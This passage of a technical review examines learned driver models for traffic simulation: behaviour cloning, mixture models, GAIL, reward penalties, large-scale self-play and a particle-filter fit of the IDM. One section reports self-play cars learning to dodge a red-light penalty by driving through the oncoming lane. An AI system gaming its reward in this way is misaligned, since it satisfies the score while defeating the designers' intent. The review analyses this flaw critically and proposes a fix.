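Even a simulator that draws its actions at random from the mixture can lose the benefit. If it makes 25 independent draws per second, the car brakes in about half of them and slows by about 1.5 m/s after one second, give or take 0.3 m/s, so it behaves nearly like the average driver again. To keep a simulated driver braking, a model needs some memory of its earlier draws.

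### Far from the data

The weights hᵢ(z) add up to one everywhere, including in situations that resemble nothing in the recordings.

In a simplified example, a mixture model has two components and closing speed is the only input. The first component describes steady following, with closing speeds centred on 0 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The second describes gentle approaches, centred on 3 m/s with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s. In the second component, the mean acceleration is −0.5 m/s², and braking increases by 0.2 m/s² for each extra 1 m/s of closing speed. The car is closing at 15 m/s on a vehicle 20 m ahead.

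That is 8 standard deviations from the centre of the second component, where its density is about 10⁻¹⁴ of the peak value. But it is 15 standard deviations from the centre of the first, where the density is smaller still by some 35 orders of magnitude. After the division, the second component has a weight of practically 1. Its rule gives

−0.5 − 0.2 × 12 = −2.9 m/s²

To avoid the collision the car would have to brake at 15²/(2 × 20), or about 5.6 m/s². It hits the vehicle ahead.

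The output gives no warning, because the spread of each component's prediction does not depend on z and is therefore the same here as in the middle of the data. In the same situation, the IDM returns an acceleration of about −50 m/s² for the previous section's example driver, travelling at 20 m/s. No car can brake that hard, but a car braking at its limit of 8 m/s² needs only 14 of the 20 metres available.

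A Gaussian mixture contains the missing warning. The denominator of hᵢ(z) is the density of the situation z, and a value of 10⁻¹⁴ times the usual one would indicate that the model is extrapolating. The division discards this density, but a program could check it first. A mixture density network never calculates it, because it learns only the conditional distribution. Its weights also add up to one in every situation, so a developer who wants a warning has to build a separate detector.

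This is why, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues rightly complain, black-box models behave dangerously in under-represented states. But the example also shows that the lack of data is only part of the problem, because the IDM was not fitted to emergencies either. Its squared gap term happens to extrapolate in a safe direction, while a linear rule learned from gentle approaches extrapolates to a gentle response.

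### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Behaviour cloning trains a model to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded situation. It treats each situation separately, so errors can build up when the model drives in closed loop. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks*, add that other road users who set out to cause a collision can easily exploit such models.

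Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated in 2010 how bad the effect can get. Let ε be the clone's average error rate per step in situations that a human driver produces, let a drive last T steps, and let each wrong step cost 1. If errors leave no trace, the expected cost is εT. If a single error can lead to a situation where the clone does everything wrong from then on, the cost can reach εT². With an error rate of 0.001 and 50 steps, the two figures are

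0.001 × 50 = 0.05  and  0.001 × 50² = 2.5

The larger figure is for the worst possible timing, when the whole risk of error falls on the first step. The model then has a 5% chance of making an immediate error, which leads to 50 wrong steps. If the risk is spread evenly over the drive, the expected number of wrong steps is about 1.3. At five steps per second, 50 steps is ten seconds of driving.

The bound is an upper limit, so a real clone may do much better. A car that drifts slightly towards the lane marking will recover if the training data contain enough examples of drivers correcting such a drift. Examples of recovery from serious mistakes are scarcer because motorway drivers seldom make such mistakes. The bound also explains why accuracy per step is a poor guide. An error rate that looks negligible in an open-loop test can be acceptable or disastrous when the clone drives, depending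 on whether it recovers from its errors.

In an early comparison of driver models, *Comparison of parametric and non-parametric approaches for vehicle speed prediction*, Lefèvre, Sun and colleagues (2014) tested written formulas and models learned from data on real motorway driving. They found that the models' relative performance varied strongly with how far ahead they had to predict. According to Okamoto and Tsiotras, in *A Comparative Study of Data-Driven Human Driver Lateral Control Models*, simple parametric models were enough for short predictions in that comparison, while more flexible models performed better over longer horizons.

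In 2017, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer trained recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier moments, to predict the distribution of a follower's acceleration on a motorway. They then used their models to drive simulated cars for ten seconds at a time. The recurrent networks generally matched or beat the baseline models at reproducing human driving, including its smoothness and small oscillations. Ordinary networks did equally well when given a longer history as input, so the advantage came from information about the recent past.

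Okamoto and Tsiotras show that a short-term prediction may prove little. They had one person steer a simulated car round a 2 km circuit at 50 km/h and tested how well several methods predicted the steering force 0.2 seconds ahead. Gaussian mixture regression did worse than a rule that repeated the previous value. It did far better than that rule on data from a mathematical model of a driver, which always responds to the same situation in the same way. They suggest that the results differed because real drivers are inconsistent.

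### Six models on the same motorway

In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) compared rule-based and cloned driver models in closed loop. They fitted six driver models to the same 40 highD recordings and ran them all on a simulated three-lane motorway 420 m long, the length of road that the highD drone filmed. Vehicles entered at realistic intervals, with speeds drawn from the recorded distribution.

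For three of the models, Jiang and colleagues paired a car-following rule with the lane-change rule MOBIL. The car-following rules were the Gipps rule, the IDM and a related rule by Stefan Krauß, which, like the Gipps rule, limits a driver's speed according to the distance needed to brake. The researchers estimated only one to three parameters of each car-following rule from the data, let these differ between drivers, and took the rest from the literature.

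The other three models were trained to copy drivers, using about 1.7 million moments of driving. Each received 48 numbers describing the car, its lane and up to seven neighbouring vehicles, and returned one acceleration along the road and one across it.

- The plain network has two layers of 64 units, or roughly 7,400 parameters, and minimises squared error.
- The mixture density network has two layers of 128 units and outputs a mixture of 15 components.
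- The attention model also receives the previous four moments, a little under a second of history, and learns which of them, and which neighbours, to give most weight.

For comparison, they added two "drivers" that accelerate, brake and steer at random. The second can swerve three times as hard as the first.

| Driver model | Crash rate | Drive-off rate | Standard deviation of acceleration (m/s²) | Average mismatch with human driving |
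|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.2 | 0.23 |
| Krauß | 0.00% | 0.00% | 12.1 | 0.29 |
| IDM | 0.06% | 0.00% | 2.1 | 0.31 |
| Plain network | 63.13% | 75.36% | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| Mixture density network | 49.35% | 41.17% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Attention model | 44.60% | 4.99% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Random | 90.75% | 52.24% | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Random, harder swerves | 98.17% | 87.16% | 2.0 | 0.06 |

The crash rates confirm that cloned networks can fail on an ordinary road. At motorway speed a car covers 420 m in about 14 seconds, and the simulation contained no staged emergencies. The three clones also ranked as expected. The plain network, which can only output an average action, crashed most, and the mixture density network did better. The attention model, which has some memory, crashed least and seldom left the road. But the networks differ in several other ways, so the experiment cannot show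 which difference mattered.

The fourth column shows the standard deviation of acceleration, which is 0.32 m/s² for the recorded drivers and 12.1 m/s² for the Krauß rule. A quarter of the Krauß rule's accelerations exceed 9 m/s², which no ordinary car can manage. The simulated Gipps drivers also accelerate and brake far too hard. The rules therefore avoided crashes partly by exceeding what real brakes and engines can do, the same loophole as in the IDM's theorem. It is not known how often they would crash with realistic limits, but a rate anywhere near 45% seems very unlikely.

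The IDM's few crashes do not contradict its guarantee, because that guarantee does not cover cut-ins. The calibration also produced very short following distances. Jiang and colleagues' estimates imply a typical time gap of about 0.37 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for the normal driver described by Kesting and colleagues, so a lane change into such a gap leaves little room between vehicles.

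The attention model has the opposite fault. Half of its accelerations lie between 0.02 and 0.08 m/s², so its cars hardly respond to anything and roughly keep their entry speed. That probably explains its crash rate better than any subtle accumulation of errors. It also explains why the attention model scored best of all eight models on the distribution of speeds. The simulator drew entry speeds from human data, so a car that keeps its entry speed will match that distribution almost perfectly.

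### Realism scores that reward crashing models

The last column of the table shows how far the distributions of speed, acceleration, gap and relative speed differ from those in highD, averaged over the four, so a lower value means a closer match. By this measure the plain network, which crashed more than any other fitted model, is the closest to human driving. The two random drivers come second and third, ahead of every rule-based model.

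The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a human distribution P and a simulated distribution Q it is

D = ∫ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)] dx

The integral is weighted by P, so it heavily penalises a model that never does something humans often do, but penalises a model much less for also doing many things humans never do. A model that accelerates at random scores well because it produces a bit of everything, while a rule that keeps every car within a narrow range scores badly. Treating each feature separately also hides dangerous combinations, such as a 5 m gap at 35 m/s, because that gap is normal in a jam and that speed is normal on an empty road.

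The divergence figures are open to some doubt. According to the quartiles in the same paper, three quarters of human drivers' speeds were above 28.0 m/s, while only a quarter of the first random driver's were above 28.8 m/s. These quartiles imply a speed divergence of at least about 0.48, but the paper gives 0.03. The calculation may involve scaling that the formula does not show, so the ranking is less trustworthy than the crash counts.

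Other measures gave similarly surprising results. The plain and mixture networks did well on coverage, the share of real driving sequences that have a simulated one close by. On a measure of how densely simulated sequences cluster around real ones, the mixture density network came first with one way of summarising the sequences, but the random driver with the harder swerves came first with another.

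These results undermine the idea that expressiveness and safety are simply opposed. Human drivers almost never crash, so a model that crashes half the time is unsafe and also inaccurate in the most important respect. The clones matched human drivers only on averages that leave out crashes.

### Crashing models as training partners

A driver model that imitates humans poorly may still provide useful traffic for training a planner. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training planners through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a reward, here mainly for driving fast without colliding. They trained each planner in traffic from one model, then tested it in traffic from all eight models, which they had refitted to the 20 highD recordings set aside for this purpose.

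Planners trained among the clones coped relatively well with rule-based traffic, while those trained among rule-based drivers generally earned less among the clones. Averaged over all the tests, planners trained with the plain network or the mixture density network were the best or fell short of the best by no more than about 1% of the range between best and worst. Training among the random drivers produced poor planners, so dangerous traffic alone was not enough. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult but structured behaviour works like adversarial training, which deliberately exposes a learner to hard cases.

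However, the averages exaggerate the effect. Five of the eight kinds of test traffic consist of clones or random drivers that crash constantly, so the overall score favours planners trained in such traffic. A low reward among the clones also does not prove that a planner learned badly, because that traffic is harder for every planner.

Comparing planners within the same test traffic is fairer. Among IDM drivers, the planner trained with the IDM earned an average reward of 26.9. The planners trained with any of the three clones earned more, but so did those trained with the Gipps and Krauß rules. This suggests that the IDM is a poor model to train with, perhaps because its drivers are so accommodating. It does not show that the clones have a particular advantage. None of the tests included human drivers.

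### Do stronger learned models have the same fault?

Jiang and colleagues' networks are tiny by current standards and learned purely by cloning. Their crash rates reflect that method at a small scale and should not be read as typical of learned driver models in 2026.

The best public evidence on stronger models comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to *TerraZero* (2026), a model receives the first 1.1 seconds of a 9.1-second recording and simulates the remaining 8 seconds in closed loop, for up to 128 road users at once. It does this 32 times, with random variation. For each measure, the evaluator turns the 32 simulations into a distribution and calculates the probability of the real outcome under it (*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, 2026). A model therefore scores better if it gives reasonable probability to both braking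 and continuing when either could happen.

The overall realism score combines measures of how vehicles move, how they interact, and whether they respect the road layout. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) lists nine such measures and notes that collisions carry extra weight. A model that crashed as often as Jiang and colleagues' clones would therefore lose points for crashes that their measures did not penalise.

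*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a version of SMART, a network that builds each vehicle's path from a vocabulary of short movements, with planners that learned by driving among copies of themselves. SMART was trained on 52 days of human driving and then trained further in closed loop. It scored 0.755 for realism, while the self-taught planners scored 0.68, or 0.725 when their training also kept them close to human behaviour. But SMART collided more often than they did. The conflict between scoring well on realism and avoiding collisions therefore persists in much stronger models, even on a benchmark that counts collisions.

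*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) presents a model trained purely by imitation, without closed-loop training, that scored 0.7145 on the official 2025 test. It trails the leaders mainly on collisions and driving off the road, which is consistent with errors building up over the eight seconds, a familiar weakness of pure imitation. Most of the leaders are trained in closed loop or, like SMART, assemble movements from a vocabulary.

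It is hard to say how much safer these models are than small clones, because the scores cannot be converted into crash rates and scores from different editions of the challenge are not strictly comparable. Cornelisse finds it hard to tell how much better 0.78 is than 0.76. The official evaluator also leaves out some road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation* reports that it favours those with a long enough recorded future, and therefore adds counts of abnormal events among all moving road users. Some developers now train on the score itself. *RLFTSim* (2026), for example, uses the benchmark's realism score as the reward for reinforcement learning, which should improve whatever the score measures but makes the score a less independent check on everything else.

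## Teaching a network not to crash: adversarial imitation, penalties and self-play

One remedy for the compounding errors of cloned driver models is to let the model drive in a simulator during training, so that it also learns from its own mistakes. This requires a score for each action, even in situations that no recorded driver faced. The score can come from a second network that measures how human the driving looks, from hand-written penalties, or from both. The finished model is still a black box, with no written driving rule at run time.

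### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, trains two neural networks against each other. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the method in 2016, and Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied it to motorway driving. One network, the policy, is the driver model. It receives 51 numbers describing the car, the lane and the surroundings, and returns a probability distribution over acceleration and turning. The other network, the discriminator, receives a situation s and an action a and returns D(s, a), an estimate of the probability that the pair came from a human recording. Training repeats four steps:

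1. The simulator puts the policy in the place of one driver in a recorded scene, and the policy drives for up to ten seconds.
2. The discriminator trains on human and simulated pairs, so that D rises for the human ones and falls for the simulated ones.
3. Each simulated pair earns the reward −log(1 − D).
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward over the whole drive, with a limit on how much the policy can change in one update.

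An action with D = 0.1 receives a reward of about 0.1, one with D = 0.5 receives 0.7, and one with D = 0.9 receives 2.3. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences, so the policy must imitate the demonstrations more closely to receive the same reward.

If the policy drifts towards the edge of the road, D is low because human examples are scarce there, so the policy receives little reward until it returns to its lane. The algorithm sums the reward over the rest of the drive, so the actions that led to the drift also lose value. The policy therefore learns both to avoid such situations and to leave them, and its errors build up less.

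The discriminator's score is a crude signal in a real emergency. If the recordings contain no such emergency, the discriminator has no basis for rating one escape above another and can only score the whole situation poorly. The review *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (2023) adds that GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward function, so the policy cannot keep learning in situations outside its training.

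The 2017 version also had a safety rule of a sort, because the simulator ended a run as soon as the car crashed, left the road or reversed. The reward was never negative, so a policy that crashed lost all the reward it could have earned in the remaining seconds.

Kuefler and colleagues used data from both NGSIM freeways and ran each model 20 times through each of 1,000 ten-second scenes. The model drove one car. The other cars repeated their recorded movements, except that a car about to hit the model's car from behind braked according to the IDM. The comparison included networks of the same design trained by behavioural cloning, a Gaussian mixture, and the IDM with MOBIL.

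The cloned network without memory predicted positions best for about the first two seconds, but then its errors built up. Over the full ten seconds, the GAIL policies had the lowest collision and off-road rates of the learned models, and only they and the rule-based model stayed on the road for long stretches. GAIL also came closest to the human rate of lane changes. Adding memory improved GAIL but mostly did not help the cloned networks, so memory alone does not stop errors from compounding.

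The GAIL policy with memory collided about as often as the IDM with MOBIL. The IDM is supposed to be collision-free, and Kuefler and colleagues suspect that it collided because the recorded cars could not respond fully to the car under test. Because the rule collided too, the test cannot show how much less safe the network is. The GAIL policy also alternated between steering slightly left and slightly right on a straight road.

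### From one car to a hundred

The 2017 policy drove a single car among recorded human drivers, whereas a traffic simulation needs the model to drive every car. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, found that the policy's driving deteriorated rapidly as it controlled more of the cars. Each copy was now driving near other copies, which behaved differently from the people it had trained among. Its small errors disrupted the cars around it, so errors compounded from car to car as well as over time.

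Their version, PS-GAIL (PS for "parameter sharing"), trains many copies of one policy together. It adds ten cars to the road every 200 rounds and finishes with 100. The team then tested the trained policies in 10,000 runs, each with 100 cars driving for 20 seconds. The PS-GAIL cars collided, braked hard and left the road less often than cars driven by the single-car policy. They also stayed closer to the positions of the real drivers, especially late in each run.

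Because all the copies share one policy and one reward, PS-GAIL tends to learn an average driver. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), an overview of this line of work, shows that plain GAIL has a similar problem. On a simulated oval track with four styles of driver, such as aggressive and passive, GAIL reproduced the differences for about 10 seconds and then drifted towards the average. A variant that first inferred each driver's style from a few seconds of earlier driving stayed accurate for longer. The four styles were four settings of the IDM and MOBIL, so a rule-based model with a handful of parameters produced more variety than GAIL could maintain. A large network may have the capacity to imitate many kinds of driver, but its training must also encourage it to keep them distinct.

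### Adding penalties

PS-GAIL still produced too many collisions. In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019), Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues kept its training method and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

- R for a collision
- R for being at least 10 centimetres off the road
- R/2 for braking at 3 m/s² or harder

If several penalties apply at once, only the largest counts. A smoothed version warns the policy earlier, with the off-road penalty growing from half a metre before the edge of the road and the braking penalty from 2 m/s². After a search, the team chose R = 2,000 for the plain penalties and R = 1,000 for the smoothed ones. They called the method RAIL, for "reward augmented imitation learning".

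They trained RAIL on the first 15 minutes of the US 101 recording and tested it on the other 30, again with 100 cars for 20 seconds. RAIL led to fewer collisions, less driving off the road and less hard braking than PS-GAIL, as expected, since the penalties target exactly these events. More interestingly, the cars also followed the real drivers' positions and speeds more closely. Even lane changes and time gaps, which the penalties don't target, became more like those of human drivers.

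The later *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) also uses imitation for most of the driving behaviour, and adds a simple reward that covers only collisions and leaving the road. The collision part of the reward is zero until another vehicle comes within 1 metre, then falls steadily to its lowest value at contact.

### What a penalty cannot do

A penalty is a rule that applies during training. It makes crashes less frequent but does not guarantee how the trained model will behave in any particular situation.

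RAIL loses its guarantee when the constraint on the policy is relaxed for training. In the 2019 paper, Bhattacharyya and colleagues first require the policy to give zero probability to every forbidden combination of situation and action, which would guarantee that it never does anything forbidden. To make training practical, they then replace this requirement with a penalty multiplied by how often the policy does something forbidden, so a policy that crashes very rarely is penalised very little.

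The paper's theorem concerns training. It shows that the policy still converges under the prohibition, provided that the networks can represent any function and the second network is perfect in every round. The team acknowledge that these conditions may not hold exactly in practice.

A penalty also affects only situations that occur in training. Training in the 2018 paper consists of 1,000 rounds with 10,000 moments of driving each, followed by 200 rounds with 40,000 each, for a total of 18 million moments. A situation that arises once in 100 million moments will probably never occur in training, and if it doesn't, the size of the penalty makes no difference. The policy may still handle the situation well if it resembles a more common one, but nothing in the method ensures this. The IDM's squared gap term, by contrast, applies to every short gap.

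Bhattacharyya and colleagues turned to a hybrid model in 2021 partly because GAIL still produced collisions. Other researchers instead vastly increased the amount of simulated driving so that it would leave out far fewer situations.

### Self-play on a large scale

In self-play, copies of a policy learn by driving among each other instead of imitating human recordings. The reward consists entirely of written goals and penalties. Self-play had already produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, applied it to driving on a larger scale than before.

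The simulator, Gigaflow, has eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated world, and one network with six million parameters controls them all. Road users are rewarded for reaching their destinations and keeping to their lanes, and penalised for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. The weights of these rewards and penalties vary at random between road users, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of the neighbours, so it has to handle drivers whose intentions are hidden.

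Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the paper's rate of under $5 per million km, the training cost less than $8,000.

When every road user was set to put safety first, a car averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. For human drivers in the United States, the paper cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, and a rate as high as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The comparison favours the policy because human drivers have to deal with glare, distraction and each other, while the simulated cars received their neighbours' positions and speeds directly and drove only among equally careful copies of the same policy.

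The policy also set new records on three benchmarks without training on any of them. One of these, Waymax, uses scenes that Waymo's vehicles recorded on real roads. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined them all and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another car drove into the policy's car, or the scene began with two road users already overlapping.

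The recorded scenes are each less than 100 metres long, so they add up to less than 4,410 km. Five avoidable collisions over that distance is one in under 900 km, compared with one incident every 3 million km when the network drives among copies of itself. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the recorded scenes include many merges and difficult turns, and errors in the recorded data contributed to some of the five collisions. Still, the figure of 3 million km is clearly a poor guide to how safely the network drives among other drivers.

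In Waymax, a version of the IDM controlled the other vehicles as they followed human paths, although the paper's summary states that the policy drove "amidst human drivers". On nuPlan, a benchmark that also uses recorded scenes and IDM traffic, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and the team attributes none of them to the policy.

### Smaller successors

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that a much smaller system, with a network of about 50,000 parameters, can work within recorded scenes. Each car starts where a recorded road user started and has to reach where that road user finished. It earns 1 point for arriving and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. After a day of training on one graphics processor, the policy drove in 10,000 unseen scenes. On average, 99.8% of the cars in a scene arrived,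 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road.

The paper contrasts this with leading imitation models from 2024, which collided in 5–6% of scenes. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because 0.44% is a share of cars, and a scene with many cars has many chances of a collision.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach, aiming to drive a real vehicle in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, on a map of the city. On Waymax, the networks collided in 2.2% and 4.3% of scenes, against 0.43% for Gigaflow. Replaying the recorded human driver gives 0.61%, so faults in the benchmark may explain most of a rate below 1%, but not most of a 2.2% rate. The Tartu networks had fewer parameters and far less training, so their results do not refute Gigaflow's, but they suggest that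 safe behaviour from self-play depends heavily on the details.

The Tartu simulator gives each driver a random penalty weight for collisions. Drivers with a weight below a tenth of the maximum took part in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a driver. The penalty thus reduces crashes. But if one driver had a low weight, the other driver's weight made little difference, since a careful driver has limited ability to prevent a collision with a careless one.

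The team also found a loophole in the penalty for running red lights. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane and penalises any car that crosses it. Some cars learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected in another simulator, CARLA. Most of the rest arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. More training would not close the loophole, because the situation was already common in training and the manoeuvre incurs no penalty. The team propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red.

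### Rare situations

Supporters of self-play argue that it creates the rare situations that recordings lack. At the start of training, the copies drive almost at random, so near-crashes are common and harmless. *TerraZero* explains that as the copies improve, so does the traffic around each one, and the interactions become harder without anyone designing them.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares a cloned network with the same network trained through self-play. The cloned network failed behind a car that was braking to a stop, because its training data contained few such moments. The self-play network slowed down, waited until the other car had stopped, and then steered around it. On the HUGSIM benchmark, self-play scored 14.6 points higher than cloning.

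However, it scored only 3.1 points more than a version trained in closed loop with one learning car at a time. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training in a simulator rather than from self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage in self-play over training a single car among recorded and IDM traffic, even though its self-play versions received twice as many training updates. There is good evidence that a simulator can supply rare situations, but much weaker evidence that the other drivers need to be copies of the car being trained.

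### Do the copies drive like people?

The main objection to self-play is that copies of a policy can develop habits that work with each other but not with people. Unlike chess, where a strong move is strong against anyone, driving also depends on shared conventions. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that a policy that earns the highest reward may be unable to coordinate safely with humans.

In the Tartu experiment, Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. A line on the side road marked where its driver should give way. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. When the team hid the lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene. This arrangement works when every car runs the same policy, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait. The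 policy had no specific reward for giving way, so training did little to teach it the human convention.

It also treated pedestrians inconsistently, stopping for 39% of those waiting at a crossing and driving in front of 15% of those already walking across.

Designers can add a reward for each missing convention, but some are hard to define. Sisask and colleagues admit that they have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has given way. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* tests a cheaper remedy. It first fits a clone to a small amount of human driving. During self-play, it then penalises the policy for choosing actions with probabilities that differ from the clone's, in whatever situations the policy gets into. The paper compares the results with SMART, the imitation model from the previous section, in 10,000 unseen scenes:

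| | Self-play alone | Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | SMART, with 52 days of human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions among copies | 1.0% | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| At-fault collisions among replayed humans | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Off-road driving among replayed humans | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, although the cars left the road more often. The remaining collisions were also less severe: only 2% changed a car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23% for self-play alone. This is partly because pure self-play rewards speed. Its cars finished their drives in 38 time steps on average, while those trained with human data took 64, kept longer gaps and gave way more often. *TerraZero* argues that such methods tie the policy to recorded behaviour and restrict what it can discover, but given these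 figures, the restriction seems well worth accepting.

The replayed humans cannot react, so this is still not a test among people. Policies trained among the replays had an even lower at-fault collision rate there (0.2–0.3%) but did worse among self-play drivers (0.8–1.2%). A good score among replays may therefore partly result from having trained among them. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) likewise finds that self-play at scale does not by itself prepare a planner for other kinds of traffic. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault collision rate of the policies trained with human data rose to 2.1–2.8%, although some of those collisions were probably unavoidable.

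PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving lorries, trains its driving policy through self-play but adds a separate layer that checks the policy's proposed paths for collisions before the lorry follows one. Unlike a training penalty, this check runs while the lorry is driving, so it applies even in situations that never arose in training. Its protection still depends on how well the system detects other road users and predicts their movements.

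## Fitting a rule to each driver while driving: the particle-filter hybrid

Models trained with GAIL still collided too often, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues returned to a written rule, the IDM. Their hybrid keeps the IDM's formula and uses recorded driving only to choose some of its parameters. In 2020 they applied it to ordinary motorway driving, with separate parameter values for each driver, and in 2021 they extended it to merging. If the approach works, a model with few parameters can still represent many different drivers.

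### Offline and online fitting

In offline fitting, a researcher collects the data first and then takes as long as necessary to fit the parameters. The result usually describes an average driver. In online fitting, a program updates its estimate with each new observation. *Estimating adaptive cruise control model parameters from on-board radar units* (2019) describes this as learning the model in a single sweep through the data. Online fitting can capture one driver's habits, but the program has little time and data to work with. A few seconds of one car's positions may be enough to estimate two or three parameters, but not to train a network with thousands of weights.

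A hierarchical model is a compromise between one set of values for all drivers and a separate set for each. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhang and Sun, 2022) fits such a model, in which each driver has their own values, drawn from a common population. This keeps a short recording from producing an extreme estimate. Zhang and Sun fitted the model offline to 20 drivers from highD, which took long computer runs.

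### Adding chance to the rule

The IDM always returns the same acceleration in the same situation, but people vary. The stochastic IDM therefore draws the acceleration from a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on the IDM's output:

acceleration ~ N(IDM acceleration, σ²)

The new parameter σ describes the driver's variability. A steady driver has a small σ and an erratic one a large σ.

In the 2020 paper, the program estimates only σ and the desired speed v₀ for each driver. The other parameters keep their default values, which match the earlier example driver's: a time gap of 1 s, a minimum gap of 2 m, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s².

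### The particle filter

A particle is one guess at a driver's parameters, in this case a pair of values for v₀ and σ. A particle filter keeps a large collection of guesses and uses the observations to discard unlikely ones. The alternative is to calculate a probability for every cell of a grid, but with ten values for each of eight parameters the grid would have 100 million cells. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives this growth in grid size as a main reason for using particle filters.

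1. **Sample.** The program draws the initial particles evenly from a grid, with steps of 0.5 m/s in desired speed and 0.1 in σ.
2. **Predict.** For each particle, it calculates where the car should be one time step later.
3. **Weight.** It compares each prediction with the car's real position and gives more weight to particles that made this position more probable.
4. **Resample.** It draws a new collection from the old one, with replacement, using the weights as probabilities. Good guesses multiply and bad ones tend to disappear.
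5. **Add noise.** It shifts some particles slightly, so that the collection does not shrink to a few identical guesses. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat with the next observation.

The prediction uses the ordinary equation of motion:

new position = old position + vΔt + ½aΔt²

Here v is the speed, a the acceleration and Δt the time step. Because a varies with standard deviation σ, the predicted position varies with standard deviation ½σΔt².

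For example, suppose that a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m behind a leader at the same speed, and that it covers 20.75 m in the next second. With three particles, the update looks like this:

| Particle | v₀ (m/s) | σ (m/s²) | IDM acceleration (m/s²) | Predicted distance (m) | Spread (m) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 20.27 | 0.25 | 10% |
| B | 26 | 0.5 | 1.55 | 20.77 | 0.25 | 62% |
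| C | 30 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 21.00 | 0.50 | 28% |

Each weight is the height of that particle's bell curve at 20.75 m, divided by the sum of the three heights. Particle C's prediction is only half a spread from the real distance, but its curve is twice as wide as B's, so its peak is half as high. A large σ reduces the penalty for errors but also lowers the weight a correct prediction receives, which lets the filter estimate σ as well as v₀.

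On average, three draws with these probabilities produce 1.9 copies of B, 0.8 of C and 0.3 of A. In 72% of cases A disappears, which would be a mistake if the driver preferred 22 m/s and had only sped up for a moment. The added noise can then move the remaining particles back towards 22 m/s. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add this noise to the 20% of particles with the highest weights, shifting v₀ by −0.5, 0 or +0.5 m/s and σ by −0.1, 0 or +0.1.

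The example uses a one-second step to keep the numbers readable. NGSIM records positions ten times per second, and over a tenth of a second the predictions of A and C differ by only 7 millimetres. A single observation therefore gives the filter very little information, so it needs many.

### Two problems in the printed equations

Both papers omit the term vΔt, the distance the car covers at its present speed, from the printed position update. With the equation as printed, particle C in the example would move the car 1 metre instead of 21. The simulations are very unlikely to have used that version, because a typical highD car covers about 140 m in five seconds and the hybrid's error there was 8 m. A later paper from the same Stanford laboratory, *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (Kruse, Yel and colleagues, 2022), includes the full equation.

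The published variance of the predicted position is also doubtful. Both papers give it as σΔt², but the full equation of motion implies ¼σ²Δt⁴, which Zhang and Sun derive before adding measurement error. With σ = 1 and a step of 0.1 seconds, the first formula gives a standard deviation of 10 cm and the second 5 mm. At 10 cm, fifty observations like the one above would shift the odds between desired speeds of 22 and 30 m/s by only about 4%, so the filter would learn very slowly.

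Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that the particles converge as the filter runs. This is weak evidence of learning, because resampling reduces the variety of particles even when the weights carry no information. Stronger evidence is that the estimated desired speeds were higher on average for highD than for NGSIM, as they should be.

### Five seconds on two motorways

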